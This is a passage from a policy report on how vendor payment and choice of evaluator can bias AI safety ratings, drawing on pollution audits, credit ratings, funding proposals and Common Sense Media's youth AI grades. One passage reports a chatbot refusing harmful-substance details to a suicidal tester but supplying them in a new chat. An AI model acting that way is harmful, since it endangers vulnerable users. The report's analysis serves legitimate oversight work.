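An estimate from 2 errors is very rough, so Lanternlist should recheck all 360 passes when a grade depends on the result. This takes much less time than the original test because Lanternlist already has the chatbot's answers. It should also recheck fails for vendors that didn't reply, or a small company with no one to read the draft will get a lower score than a large company with an identical product.

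Readers should be able to see what changed. METR set a good example in March 2026, when it published its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report together, with an appendix on the differences. It did the same in May for its review of another Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). A log is more practical for a rater with hundreds of scores. It should list each contested item, the first and final scores, the reason for any change and who asked for it.

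Efros's *Resolved Scoring Challenges* describes a log of this kind for an index of AI vendors' governance. Vendors, their customers and independent researchers can all challenge a score, and a researcher accepts, rejects or defers the challenge, usually within 14 days. The index publishes the reasoning but hides the challenger's name and company, giving only a category such as "vendor representative". Letting customers and researchers object is a good idea, because they may notice scores that are too high. Hiding a customer's name makes sense too. But readers also need to know whether a vendor representative was contesting their own company's low score or a rival's high one, and they can't tell from the category alone.

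The log can give the number of redactions, the type of secret involved and whether any conclusion depends on the missing text. METR now puts a statement of this sort near the top of its reports, which can tell readers more than the blacked-out text alone. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four AI companies, said that except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

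Finally, the rater should print the vendor's reply in full next to the grade, up to a word limit that is the same for every vendor. The rater may answer the reply but shouldn't edit it, except to remove private data or anything unlawful. If the vendor declines to reply, the rater should say so in neutral words, since a small company may have lacked the time.

### What a published rebuttal cannot repair

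A published rebuttal works only for people who read it. Brightmoor's grade will appear in newspaper lists, procurement spreadsheets and competitors' advertisements, usually without Brightmoor's 300-word rebuttal. Likewise, if Lanternlist gave the chatbot a generous B, people who see only the grade will miss a critic's objection further down the page.

Even readers who see both sides often can't tell who is right. A parent who reads that Lanternlist found 40 dangerous answers, and that Brightmoor considers 12 of the prompts unfair, can't settle the argument without seeing the prompts. The parent will probably be left with a vague feeling that the grade is disputed, which helps a vendor with a bad product. Publishing a sample of the contested prompts and answers would help readers more than another round of statements.

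A reply also cannot restore evidence the vendor removed or tests it kept out of scope. If the agreement excluded voice mode, Brightmoor has no reason to mention it in its rebuttal.

When the vendor is right, the rater should correct the grade instead of publishing a rebuttal beside it. If Lanternlist did test last year's version of the chatbot, it should withdraw the C and test the current version. Printing Brightmoor's complaint beside the C would leave a false grade in circulation under Lanternlist's name.

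## Changing who pays and who chooses the rater

Disclosure, separation and fair reply procedures all let the vendor choose its evaluator and usually pay it. A more drastic remedy is to remove the vendor's choice, its direct payment or both. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire the people who measured their emissions.

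### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the original rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed their certification to be revoked for inaccurate reports.

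Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, inferred from the low prices that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

With the regulator's help, researchers ran a trial on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of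 the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules. They found 59 percent of readings for particles in chimney gases above the legal limit, while auditors had reported 7 percent. Auditors put 73 percent of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

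Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent for air and water pollutants together, though the fall in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the overall effect also depends on a few plants with extreme readings, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent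 of readings.

Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalised after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70 percent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. An honest AI safety rating may likewise do little to change a vendor's behaviour unless buyers or regulators act on it.

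### What the trial can and cannot credit

The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got every part and the sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, or a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. With rechecks alone, plants would still choose whom to hire, so auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

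Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus began for everyone at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the jump.

The central pool also differed from most proposals for AI because the researchers raised the money themselves. The trial therefore did not test a pool that the audited companies fund and might try to control.

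Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. The regulator approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait for the court, and they took effect in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. But as of 2019, officials were still reviewing the reports rather than sending anyone to repeat the measurements, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The trial doesn't show how well random assignment and fixed fees work without rechecks. Two other Indian states considered similar schemes and kept their existing rules.

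Rechecks would be harder to apply to AI ratings than random assignment would, because a letter grade involves judgement, whereas a water sample has a correct reading. A second evaluator could still rerun a sample of the prompts on the same model version and rescore the answers, if the vendor kept that version available.

AI evaluators also do fewer jobs than auditors, so a larger share of their work would need to be rechecked. Suppose an auditor falsifies every report, each report has a 20 percent chance of a recheck, and a recheck always exposes the fraud. The auditor would have an 11 percent chance of avoiding detection through ten reports (0.8¹⁰). An AI evaluator that also falsified every report but completed only three a year would have a 51 percent chance of avoiding detection for the year (0.8³). Rechecking half of its reports would lower that to about 12 percent.

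### Five ways to pay for ratings

Gujarat's scheme is one of several alternatives to letting each vendor hire its own rater. All of them still leave someone with influence over the rater, and most do not by themselves give the rater access to unreleased models.

| Arrangement | Who could still apply pressure | Who bears the cost | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The largest contributors and whoever runs the fund | Vendors | If contributors agree to give it |
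| Assignment by a regulator | Vendors that lobby the regulator, and politicians | Usually vendors, through set fees | Yes, if the law requires it |
| Buyer-pays | The largest subscribers | Buyers | Rarely |
| Public evaluator | Ministers and legislators | Taxpayers | By agreement, unless the law requires it |
| Philanthropy | Large donors | Donors | By the vendor's invitation |

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled industry fund called the AI Assessment Fund. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. As a precedent, Koivula and Tlaie cite an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure boilers after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865.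 It grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies.

Given spending at the time, each company would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. The upper figure is more than three times the total contributions METR received in 2024, so the fund could support several evaluators of METR's size.

A voluntary fund would still depend on its largest members. If five companies gave $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, the largest could remove a third of the budget by leaving. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, is partly protected against this. Kalkar and colleagues note that Meta put an initial $130 million for the board into an irrevocable trust. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. A pooled fund would also become many evaluators' main customer, so they might hesitate to criticise the people who run it.

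A regulator can choose the evaluator and still make the company pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has this power over financial firms. When it orders an outside review, either the authority or the firm may appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the total cost of Gujarat's new system at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and the benefits at about $7,300. An AI evaluation would cost far more. However, a regulator would have one large advantage over a voluntary fund, because a law could require vendors to admit whichever evaluator the regulator chose. Vendors could still lobby the regulator for a lenient list of evaluators, and a government that wanted to attract AI companies might agree. Gujarat limits this problem by using software to assign auditors, so officials can't choose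 who audits a particular plant.

**Buyer-pays.** S&P's ratings rose after it began charging issuers instead of investors, which supports charging the users of a rating. But collecting the money is difficult. Suppose Lanternlist needs $100,000 to test a chatbot that 1,000 school districts use. If every district paid, each would owe $100. But districts can easily share a grade, so most will wait for someone else to buy it. If only 50 pay, the price rises to $2,000, and some of those will drop out too.

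Buyers also can't give a rater access to a vendor's internal systems. A very large customer might be able to insist on access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing contracts. Insurers could become important customers for ratings, since they lose money if a rating is too generous, but they might prefer one that is too harsh because it would justify a higher premium.

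**Public evaluators.** A government institute depends on the government to renew its budget rather than on vendors for contracts. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, capacity and speed. Public funding also does not guarantee an institute control over a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined three joint testing exercises by a network of ten national AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there was no record of it running a model itself.

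**Philanthropy.** METR refuses payment from AI companies, which shows that donors can support a leading evaluator. But Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. They wrote before METR raised $71 million in commitments, though that money supports only one evaluator. Donors also can't force vendors to give evaluators access.

### A test case from credit ratings

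Regulators could let vendors keep choosing their raters but make it easier for others to check the raters' work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried this with credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis by amending its Rule 17g-5.

The amendment covers securities backed by pools of loans. When an issuer hires a rating agency, it must promise to post everything it tells that agency on a password-protected website at the same time, so that other registered agencies can read it. The SEC hoped this would let more agencies rate the same securities, improving competition and quality. An agency that inflated a grade to please the issuer would risk embarrassment if a competitor published a lower one. An agency that looks up ten or more securities in a year must rate at least 10 percent of them, a requirement meant to discourage agencies from reading the information without issuing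 ratings.

Hardly anyone seems to have used the website for its main purpose. The trade groups CREFC, MBA and SIFMA said in their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) that they knew of no unsolicited ratings issued under the rule since it took effect in 2010. They want the SEC to abolish the posting requirement, and their detailed evidence comes from commercial property, so their statement does not settle the question for every market. But they would probably have noticed if competing ratings had been common.

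Defenders of the rule included Kevin Duignan of the rating agency Fitch, who said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013) that it had ended the advantage of agencies with better information. Some agencies also published unsolicited comments on their competitors' ratings, according to *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*. But a comment is cheaper than a full rating and commits the agency to less.

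Uptake was most likely low because the rule gave competitors information but no money. A second agency had to do the analysis at its own expense and risked offending an issuer that might otherwise have hired it later. A similar rule for AI might work somewhat better, because donor-funded nonprofit evaluators could use the access without finding a customer. But many raters would probably not use a right to inspect models unless somebody also paid for the inspection.

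Congress had asked the SEC to study a bolder remedy, in which a third party would assign rating agencies to securities. In December 2012 the SEC's staff compared this system with changes to Rule 17g-5 and with other ways of paying agencies, and recommended holding a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. Issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

The SEC bars a credit rating agency from rating a client that provides 10 percent or more of its yearly net revenue, to limit the agency's dependence on any one client. In March 2026 the SEC denied the agency Egan-Jones a temporary exemption after a client requested an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). AI evaluators have too few large customers to meet such a limit easily, which is another argument for a pooled fund.

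### Proposals for AI evaluators

The November 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues sets out the most detailed plan for separating payment from the choice of rater. Licensed bodies called independent verification organisations would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Companies would have to pay for verification but could neither choose the verifier nor influence its findings.

A law would require companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex work. One body would decide which organisations qualify as verifiers, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign and pay them. Verifiers would bid for each job by submitting a test plan, and a committee would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. A company could object to its assigned verifier because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications,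 but not because it preferred another verifier.

The administrator would pay verifiers for completing agreed stages of the work. Verifiers could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, and they could not sell advice to the companies they assess. If a company withheld evidence, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, rather than giving the company a pass.

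Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto. Gujarat had not introduced this kind of recheck by 2019. The oversight body would also review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints.

Competitive bidding is the riskiest part of the plan. It gives a committee discretion that software removed in Gujarat, and it takes time. Leading AI companies release a model about every two months on average, so bidding for each one could delay the release or the evaluation. The administrator could instead pick several qualified verifiers through bidding and assign them at random to companies for a year or more. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

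The plan needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator for disputes about access, and organisations that certify individual evaluators and validate test methods. Many of these do not exist yet. That is a lot of institutions for a small field, and the cost of the paperwork could favour large firms. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this advantage by adjusting the requirements to a verifier's size.

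Readers also can't easily tell a light check from a deep one, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

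The assurance levels would make many published findings easier to interpret. A finding of "no serious problems" means much less at level 1, where the evaluator may have relied on what the company chose to provide. But a high level does not show who picked the evaluator. An evaluator with deep access could still be eager for another contract, while a randomly assigned one might see very little. Evaluators should therefore publish the assurance level, who chose them, and who paid.

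Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several members of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain business from an audit requirement. This is a reason to look closely at whether the promised oversight of auditors would be strict, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

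### What companies must do now

Current rules mostly govern who may call themselves an auditor or how often audits must happen. They do little to stop vendors from choosing and paying their own auditors.

| Measure | Status and main requirement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary; six companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | The company | The company |
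| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; verifiers need state designation by 2028, and AI auditors must register by 2029 | Whoever orders the evaluation | Whoever orders it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law; large frontier developers need yearly audits from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; companies that sign must get independent assessments in some situations | The company | Normally the company |
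| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026; assessments every six months | Presumably the developer, from licensed evaluators | Presumably the developer |

The entries for Illinois and the FRONTIER AI Act are inferences. Kalkar and colleagues do not describe an assignment system or common fund in either measure, and without one the developer would normally hire the rater.

The White House Accord has the nearest deadline. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore pick auditors before they know all the standards those auditors may have to check. Kalkar and colleagues fear that such voluntary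 arrangements will devalue independent verification.

California still lets AI companies go without a verifier. Illinois makes audits compulsory and requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. That requirement could be demanding, since an audit firm that gets a third of its income from one developer is hardly independent of it in the ordinary sense. But the law would have little effect if auditors could qualify just by owning no shares in the developer.

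Connecticut has started a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in its favour in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also makes a lenient finding more valuable to them.

Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when independent assessments are necessary. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way.

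The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill with bipartisan support, would require the largest US developers to undergo assessments by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. Licensing would exclude some incompetent or compromised evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the rest. Before 2008, banks similarly shopped among government-recognized credit rating agencies for a top rating.

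The consequences of an assessment also matter. In Gujarat, plants with moderate violations had little to fear and mostly did not clean up. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Accurate findings about lesser harms would then have to influence companies through customers, insurers or the courts.

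### The case for letting companies choose

AI companies have reasonable arguments for picking their own assessors. An evaluator with deep access may see trade secrets, customers' data and details that would help someone steal a model. A leak would harm the company, so it will want a say in who gets that access. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and security testers, but they normally choose those firms.

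Assigning evaluators at random could also send a biology specialist to test a cybersecurity model, or replace a good team just as it begins to understand the product. An evaluator that already knows a company's systems can start sooner and may notice changes that a newcomer would miss.

Companies can also argue that competition rewards good work. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under Gujarat's old system, but this was not enough to keep most auditors honest.

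AI companies could also cite Rule 17g-5 to argue against having to share everything with every qualified rater. According to CREFC, MBA and SIFMA, the rule's duty to post even spoken information led issuers to replace live conversations with written messages, which made it harder for agencies to get timely answers. A similar duty could make AI companies' staff more guarded too.

These arguments support checking evaluators' security and skills more than they support letting the company choose its evaluator freely. An oversight body could vet evaluators before assigning them, match specialists to suitable work and keep each team in place for two or three years. The company could object to an assignment for a documented reason, such as an evaluator's ties to a competitor.

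Even a limited choice of rater can help a vendor a lot. In the earlier example of five honest raters, Brightmoor could lower its chatbot's expected failure rate from 10 to 7.7 percent by picking the most lenient. The table shows how much of that advantage remains when Brightmoor's choice is limited.

| How Brightmoor gets its rater | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| Chooses freely from all five | 7.7% |
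| Chooses from a random shortlist of three | 8.3% |
| Rejects two, then gets one at random | 8.9% |
| Rejects one, then gets one at random | 9.4% |
| Gets one of the five at random | 10.0% |

Letting a company choose its evaluator from a shortlist of three preserves almost three quarters of the advantage it would get from a free choice. Letting it reject two evaluators without giving reasons preserves nearly half. If a company rejects an evaluator on security grounds, the oversight body should therefore check the reason and publish the number of rejections. It should also remove an evaluator that poses a real security risk from every company's list, since an evaluator that can't protect Brightmoor's secrets is unlikely to protect those of other companies.

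## Testing published ratings for favour to paying vendors

Most vendors still choose and pay their own raters, so readers need a way to check whether the money affects the grades. They can't watch a rater's staff at work, but they can compare its published grades for customers and non-customers, a vendor's grades before and after it began to pay, or the rater's grades with those of other raters. All of these comparisons can make an honest rater look biased.

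### Customers and non-customers

Suppose Lanternlist has graded 40 chatbots. The 20 from paying vendors fail 8 percent of prompts on average, and the other 20 fail 11 percent. The gap may reflect favour, or safer vendors may be more willing to pay because they expect to do well. For example, the gap could arise without favour if chatbots from vendors with a safety team fail 7 percent of prompts, the rest fail 12 percent, and most of the paying vendors have such a team.

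| | Vendors with a safety team | Vendors without one | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 16 | 4 | 8% |
| Non-customers | 4 | 16 | 11% |

The whole gap appears even though Lanternlist graded everyone fairly. It disappears if the outsider compares customers with non-customers separately for vendors with safety teams and vendors without them. But this works only for differences that outsiders can see. A vendor may know from its own tests that its chatbot is unusually good, and buy an evaluation for that reason.

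A ratings advantage that grows with the vendor's payment is harder to explain without favouritism than one that doesn't. Jiang and colleagues found signs of this pattern in S&P's credit ratings. An outsider can't test for it unless the rater publishes what each vendor pays.

The comparison also needs the results that never appeared, in case customers released only their best scores.

### The same vendor before and after it pays

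Comparing a vendor's results before and after it becomes a customer removes the effect of any lasting difference between vendors, such as a better safety team. Suppose Brightmoor's failure rate falls from 11 to 8 percent after it becomes a customer. Over the same period, the average for vendors that never paid falls from 12 to 10 percent, perhaps because the underlying models improved.

Brightmoor's extra improvement = (11 − 8) − (12 − 10) = 1 percentage point

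Only that one point needs an explanation. Brightmoor may have started paying just as it launched a safer version, or Lanternlist's paid advice may have helped Brightmoor fix real faults.

A vendor's grade can also improve by chance after it buys help. Vendors are most likely to buy help after a bad grade, and bad grades are partly bad luck. In a test of 400 prompts, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 10 percent will often have a measured rate 1.5 percentage points above or below that. If the measured rate happens to be 13 percent, the next one will probably be close to 10 percent, whether or not the chatbot's maker pays. An outsider can reduce this problem by averaging several earlier grades, or by comparing the vendor with non-customers that had equally bad grades.

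### Other raters' grades

If Lanternlist ranks its customers four places higher on average than other raters do, and ranks other vendors about the same, a school has reason to be suspicious. But the gap could also arise because the raters measure different things. Lanternlist might test how a chatbot handles a distressed teenager, while another rater grades the company's published policies. Customers may also give Lanternlist access to safeguards that other raters can't see. Agreement between raters is weak evidence of impartiality if the same vendors pay all of them.

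Having other people grade the same evidence is more informative. If a rater publishes its prompts and the products' answers, an outsider can remove the vendors' names and ask new graders to score the answers. Any lead that paying vendors have under the original graders but lose under the new ones is unlikely to come from better products. The new graders may still recognise a chatbot by its style, and they can't correct for a biased choice of prompts.

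Scores near grade boundaries offer a separate test. In Gujarat, auditors chosen by the plants reported most particle readings as just under the legal limit. If many of Lanternlist's customers scored between 7 and 8 percent, just inside a B, and few scored between 8 and 9 percent, while non-customers' scores showed no such gap, it would suggest that someone was adjusting customers' scores to give them a B. Customers might also stop improving their products once they reach a B, which could explain why many scored just inside the grade but not why so few just missed it.

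### How many products a test needs

All these comparisons need more grades than most AI raters have. The difference between the averages of two groups, each with n products, has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the grades. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of exceeding that line, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. If d is the true difference in standard deviations:

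d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 63 products in each group (15.68 ÷ 0.25). If grades on a five-step scale have a standard deviation of one step, that difference is half a step, equivalent to raising half of the paying vendors' products by one grade.

| True favour, in standard deviations | Products needed in each group |
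|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 251 |

Adding more products from non-customers helps only up to a point. A rater with 40 products from customers would need 146 from non-customers to detect a favour of half a standard deviation. With fewer than 32 products from customers, no number from non-customers would be enough, because the customers' average would still be too uncertain.

Before-and-after comparisons need fewer vendors, because a product's earlier grade predicts much of its later one. If the correlation between the two grades is 0.8, about 26 paying vendors and 26 others would be enough. But every vendor in the paying group must have started paying between the two grades, and the rater must have used the same test both times.

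With only 10 products each from paying and non-paying vendors, a test would miss favouritism of half a standard deviation about four times in five, so passing it does not show that a rater is fair.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The Youth AI Safety Institute is a useful real case because it takes money from AI companies and publishes its grades. Common Sense Media launched it on May 5 to test the AI products that children use, much as crash tests do for cars (Common Sense Media, 2026). Its $20 million yearly budget comes partly from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest.

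The institute claims complete editorial independence. Common Sense Media asks a company for information before testing and finishes the assessment whether or not the company replies. It shows the company the findings before publication and considers factual corrections, but the company can't approve or edit the work. The advisory board excludes current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations, but this rule doesn't cover past jobs. One adviser, John Giannandrea, used to run search and AI at Google, whose products the institute grades.

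Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* names the funders without saying how much each gave or when. A reader can't tell whether the three industry-related funders provide 5 percent of the budget or most of it.

The writer John Gruber (2026) hoped the project would work but was "skeptical about the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". Geoffrey Fowler, who left journalism to join the institute, wrote in his newsletter that the funders "get no say over what we publish". He added that Jeff Bezos's ownership of The Washington Post had not softened his criticism of Amazon there. Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, told Hendrix that companies "yelled at" the organisation all the time over its ratings and that people could judge the institute by its rigour.

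Both sides could be right, because even if funders have no say over the grades, staff may still feel the pressure that Moore and colleagues found in auditors who believed they were fair.

#### Ties to OpenAI before the funding

Common Sense Media's relationship with OpenAI is older than the institute. In January 2024, the two announced a partnership to write AI guidelines and educational materials and to pick family-friendly tools for OpenAI's GPT Store, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Common Sense Media on kids' safety* (2024).

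OpenAI's lobbyists later opposed a California bill on children's use of chatbots that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then each proposed a ballot measure. On January 9, 2026, they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written. The measure would require AI companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and undergo independent child-safety audits.

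Some advocates distrusted the deal. One critic told LAist that the measure would be difficult to strengthen if voters approved it, because changes would need a two-thirds vote in the legislature. A shared campaign also gives a rater a reason to stay on good terms with its ally, even without payment. Mandatory audits might bring work or influence to organisations that test AI for children, such as the institute.

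#### The grades and their dates

When the institute opened, Common Sense Media's risk ratings were lower on average for two products from the institute's funders than for two from companies not on its list of funders. Of the funders' products, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT High and Anthropic's chatbot Moderate (*Claude*, 2026). Of the other two, it had rated Google's school product High (*Gemini K–12*, 2026) and xAI's chatbot Unacceptable (*Grok*, 2026).

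| Date | Product or event | On the institute's funder list? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2025 | ChatGPT | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation | High |
| January 9, 2026 | Gemini K–12 | No | High |
| January 22, 2026 | Grok | No | Unacceptable |
| March 25, 2026 | Claude | Yes, Anthropic | Moderate |
| May 5, 2026 | Institute announces its funders | | |
| July 15, 2026 | Google's AI search features | No | Unacceptable |
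| October 7, 2026 | ChatGPT, including its new teen mode | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation | Unacceptable |

If the five risk levels (Minimal, Low, Moderate, High and Unacceptable) count as 1 to 5, the funders' products averaged 3.5 in May and the other two averaged 4.5. Four products are far too few to show that this one-step gap reflects favour. There are six ways to pick two products out of four, so even if both funders' products had been rated less risky than both of the others, a random draw would produce that result one time in six. In fact, ChatGPT and Gemini K–12 tied, and a random draw would do at least as well for the funders one time in three. With ChatGPT's October grade in place of the earlier one, the gap shrinks to half a step and the chance rises to one in two.

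The dates also weaken the critic's case. All four grades in the May comparison came before the institute announced its funders, so they show favour only if the money, or talks about it, had already influenced the grades. This is possible for Claude, whose grade came six weeks before the announcement, since donors and charities usually discuss large gifts well in advance. It is less likely for ChatGPT, although OpenAI had been a partner since 2024.

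Claude's better grade may simply reflect a safer product. Common Sense Media's *Claude* describes a chatbot that persistently directs people in crisis towards help and refuses to act as a friend. It also reports serious failures. After a tester showed signs of suicidal thinking, Claude refused to give details about harmful substances but supplied them when the tester opened a new chat. Under the heading "The core promise is gone," the assessment also criticises Anthropic for weakening a promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards.

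The institute also considers reach in its grades, treating a given failure rate as more serious in a product that millions of children use. Relatively few teenagers report using Claude, which is meant for adults, so ChatGPT could receive a worse grade than Claude even if the two gave identical answers.

The Future of Life Institute's July index offers some support for Common Sense Media's ranking, since it also put Anthropic first and gave xAI a failing grade. But that index covers whole companies and large-scale risks, so it is weak evidence of whether Claude is safe for a 14-year-old.

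#### ChatGPT's grade after the funding

Among the funders' products in the table, only ChatGPT was graded both before and after the announcement, and its grade got worse. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before and half from after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026. It calls on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

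Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. ChatGPT provided one for 77 percent of these before the launch and 74 percent after. The share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. In a separate test with more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating set off no parental alerts within an hour.

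OpenAI told Marketplace that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate" (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). OpenAI had said when it reviewed the draft that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute checked and found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. It published OpenAI's point in an editorial note but stood by its interpretation.

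OpenAI's objection weakens the finding about alerts, but the grade doesn't depend on that finding alone. The institute requires a product to detect at least 95 percent of clear crises in each category of severe harm, and ChatGPT fell short in three of five categories. Under the institute's rules, that failure makes the rating for keeping children safe Unacceptable.

Giving a funder the worst possible grade is some evidence against simple favour, but the evidence would be stronger if both ChatGPT grades came from the same test. The institute had added new tests for severe harms and says the assessments don't directly measure how the product changed. The latest assessment also combined a general review with a review of mental health support, which Common Sense Media had already found unsafe in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025. ChatGPT had also missed the 95 percent threshold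 before the teen mode, so a stricter test could explain the drop from High to Unacceptable.

Grades had also been getting worse for companies outside the list of funders. Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks* (2024) rated Claude's risk Minimal and Gemini's Low. By March 2026, Claude was rated Moderate and Google's school version of Gemini was rated High, each two steps worse than the 2024 grade. A before-and-after test on these grades would find no favour to Google, but it would compare different Google products, both graded before the funding.

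A harsh grade doesn't rule out milder favour either. "Unacceptable" is the lowest grade, so a company that gave the institute nothing might have received the same grade with a harsher report. The grade could also reflect the opposite pressure, since an institute that critics accuse of being soft on OpenAI has a reason to be hard on it.

#### Who counts as a non-funder

Google is not on the institute's list of funders, but it may have other ties to the wider organisation. Gemini's school version holds a Common Sense Privacy Seal, according to Common Sense's *Privacy Evaluation for Gemini in Google Workspace for Education*. Common Sense Privacy, which awards the seal, was spun out of Common Sense Media and helps companies with their privacy practices, as its chief executive, Li, explains. Neither page makes clear whether Google paid for anything.

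Common Sense Media's other donors have included technology executives and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The initiative's co-founder, Mark Zuckerberg, runs Meta, another company whose chatbot Common Sense Media has graded. If an outside tester puts a company with hidden ties in the "non-funder" group, any favour towards it will make the two groups' ratings look more alike and hide the effect of funding.

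### What a rater should publish

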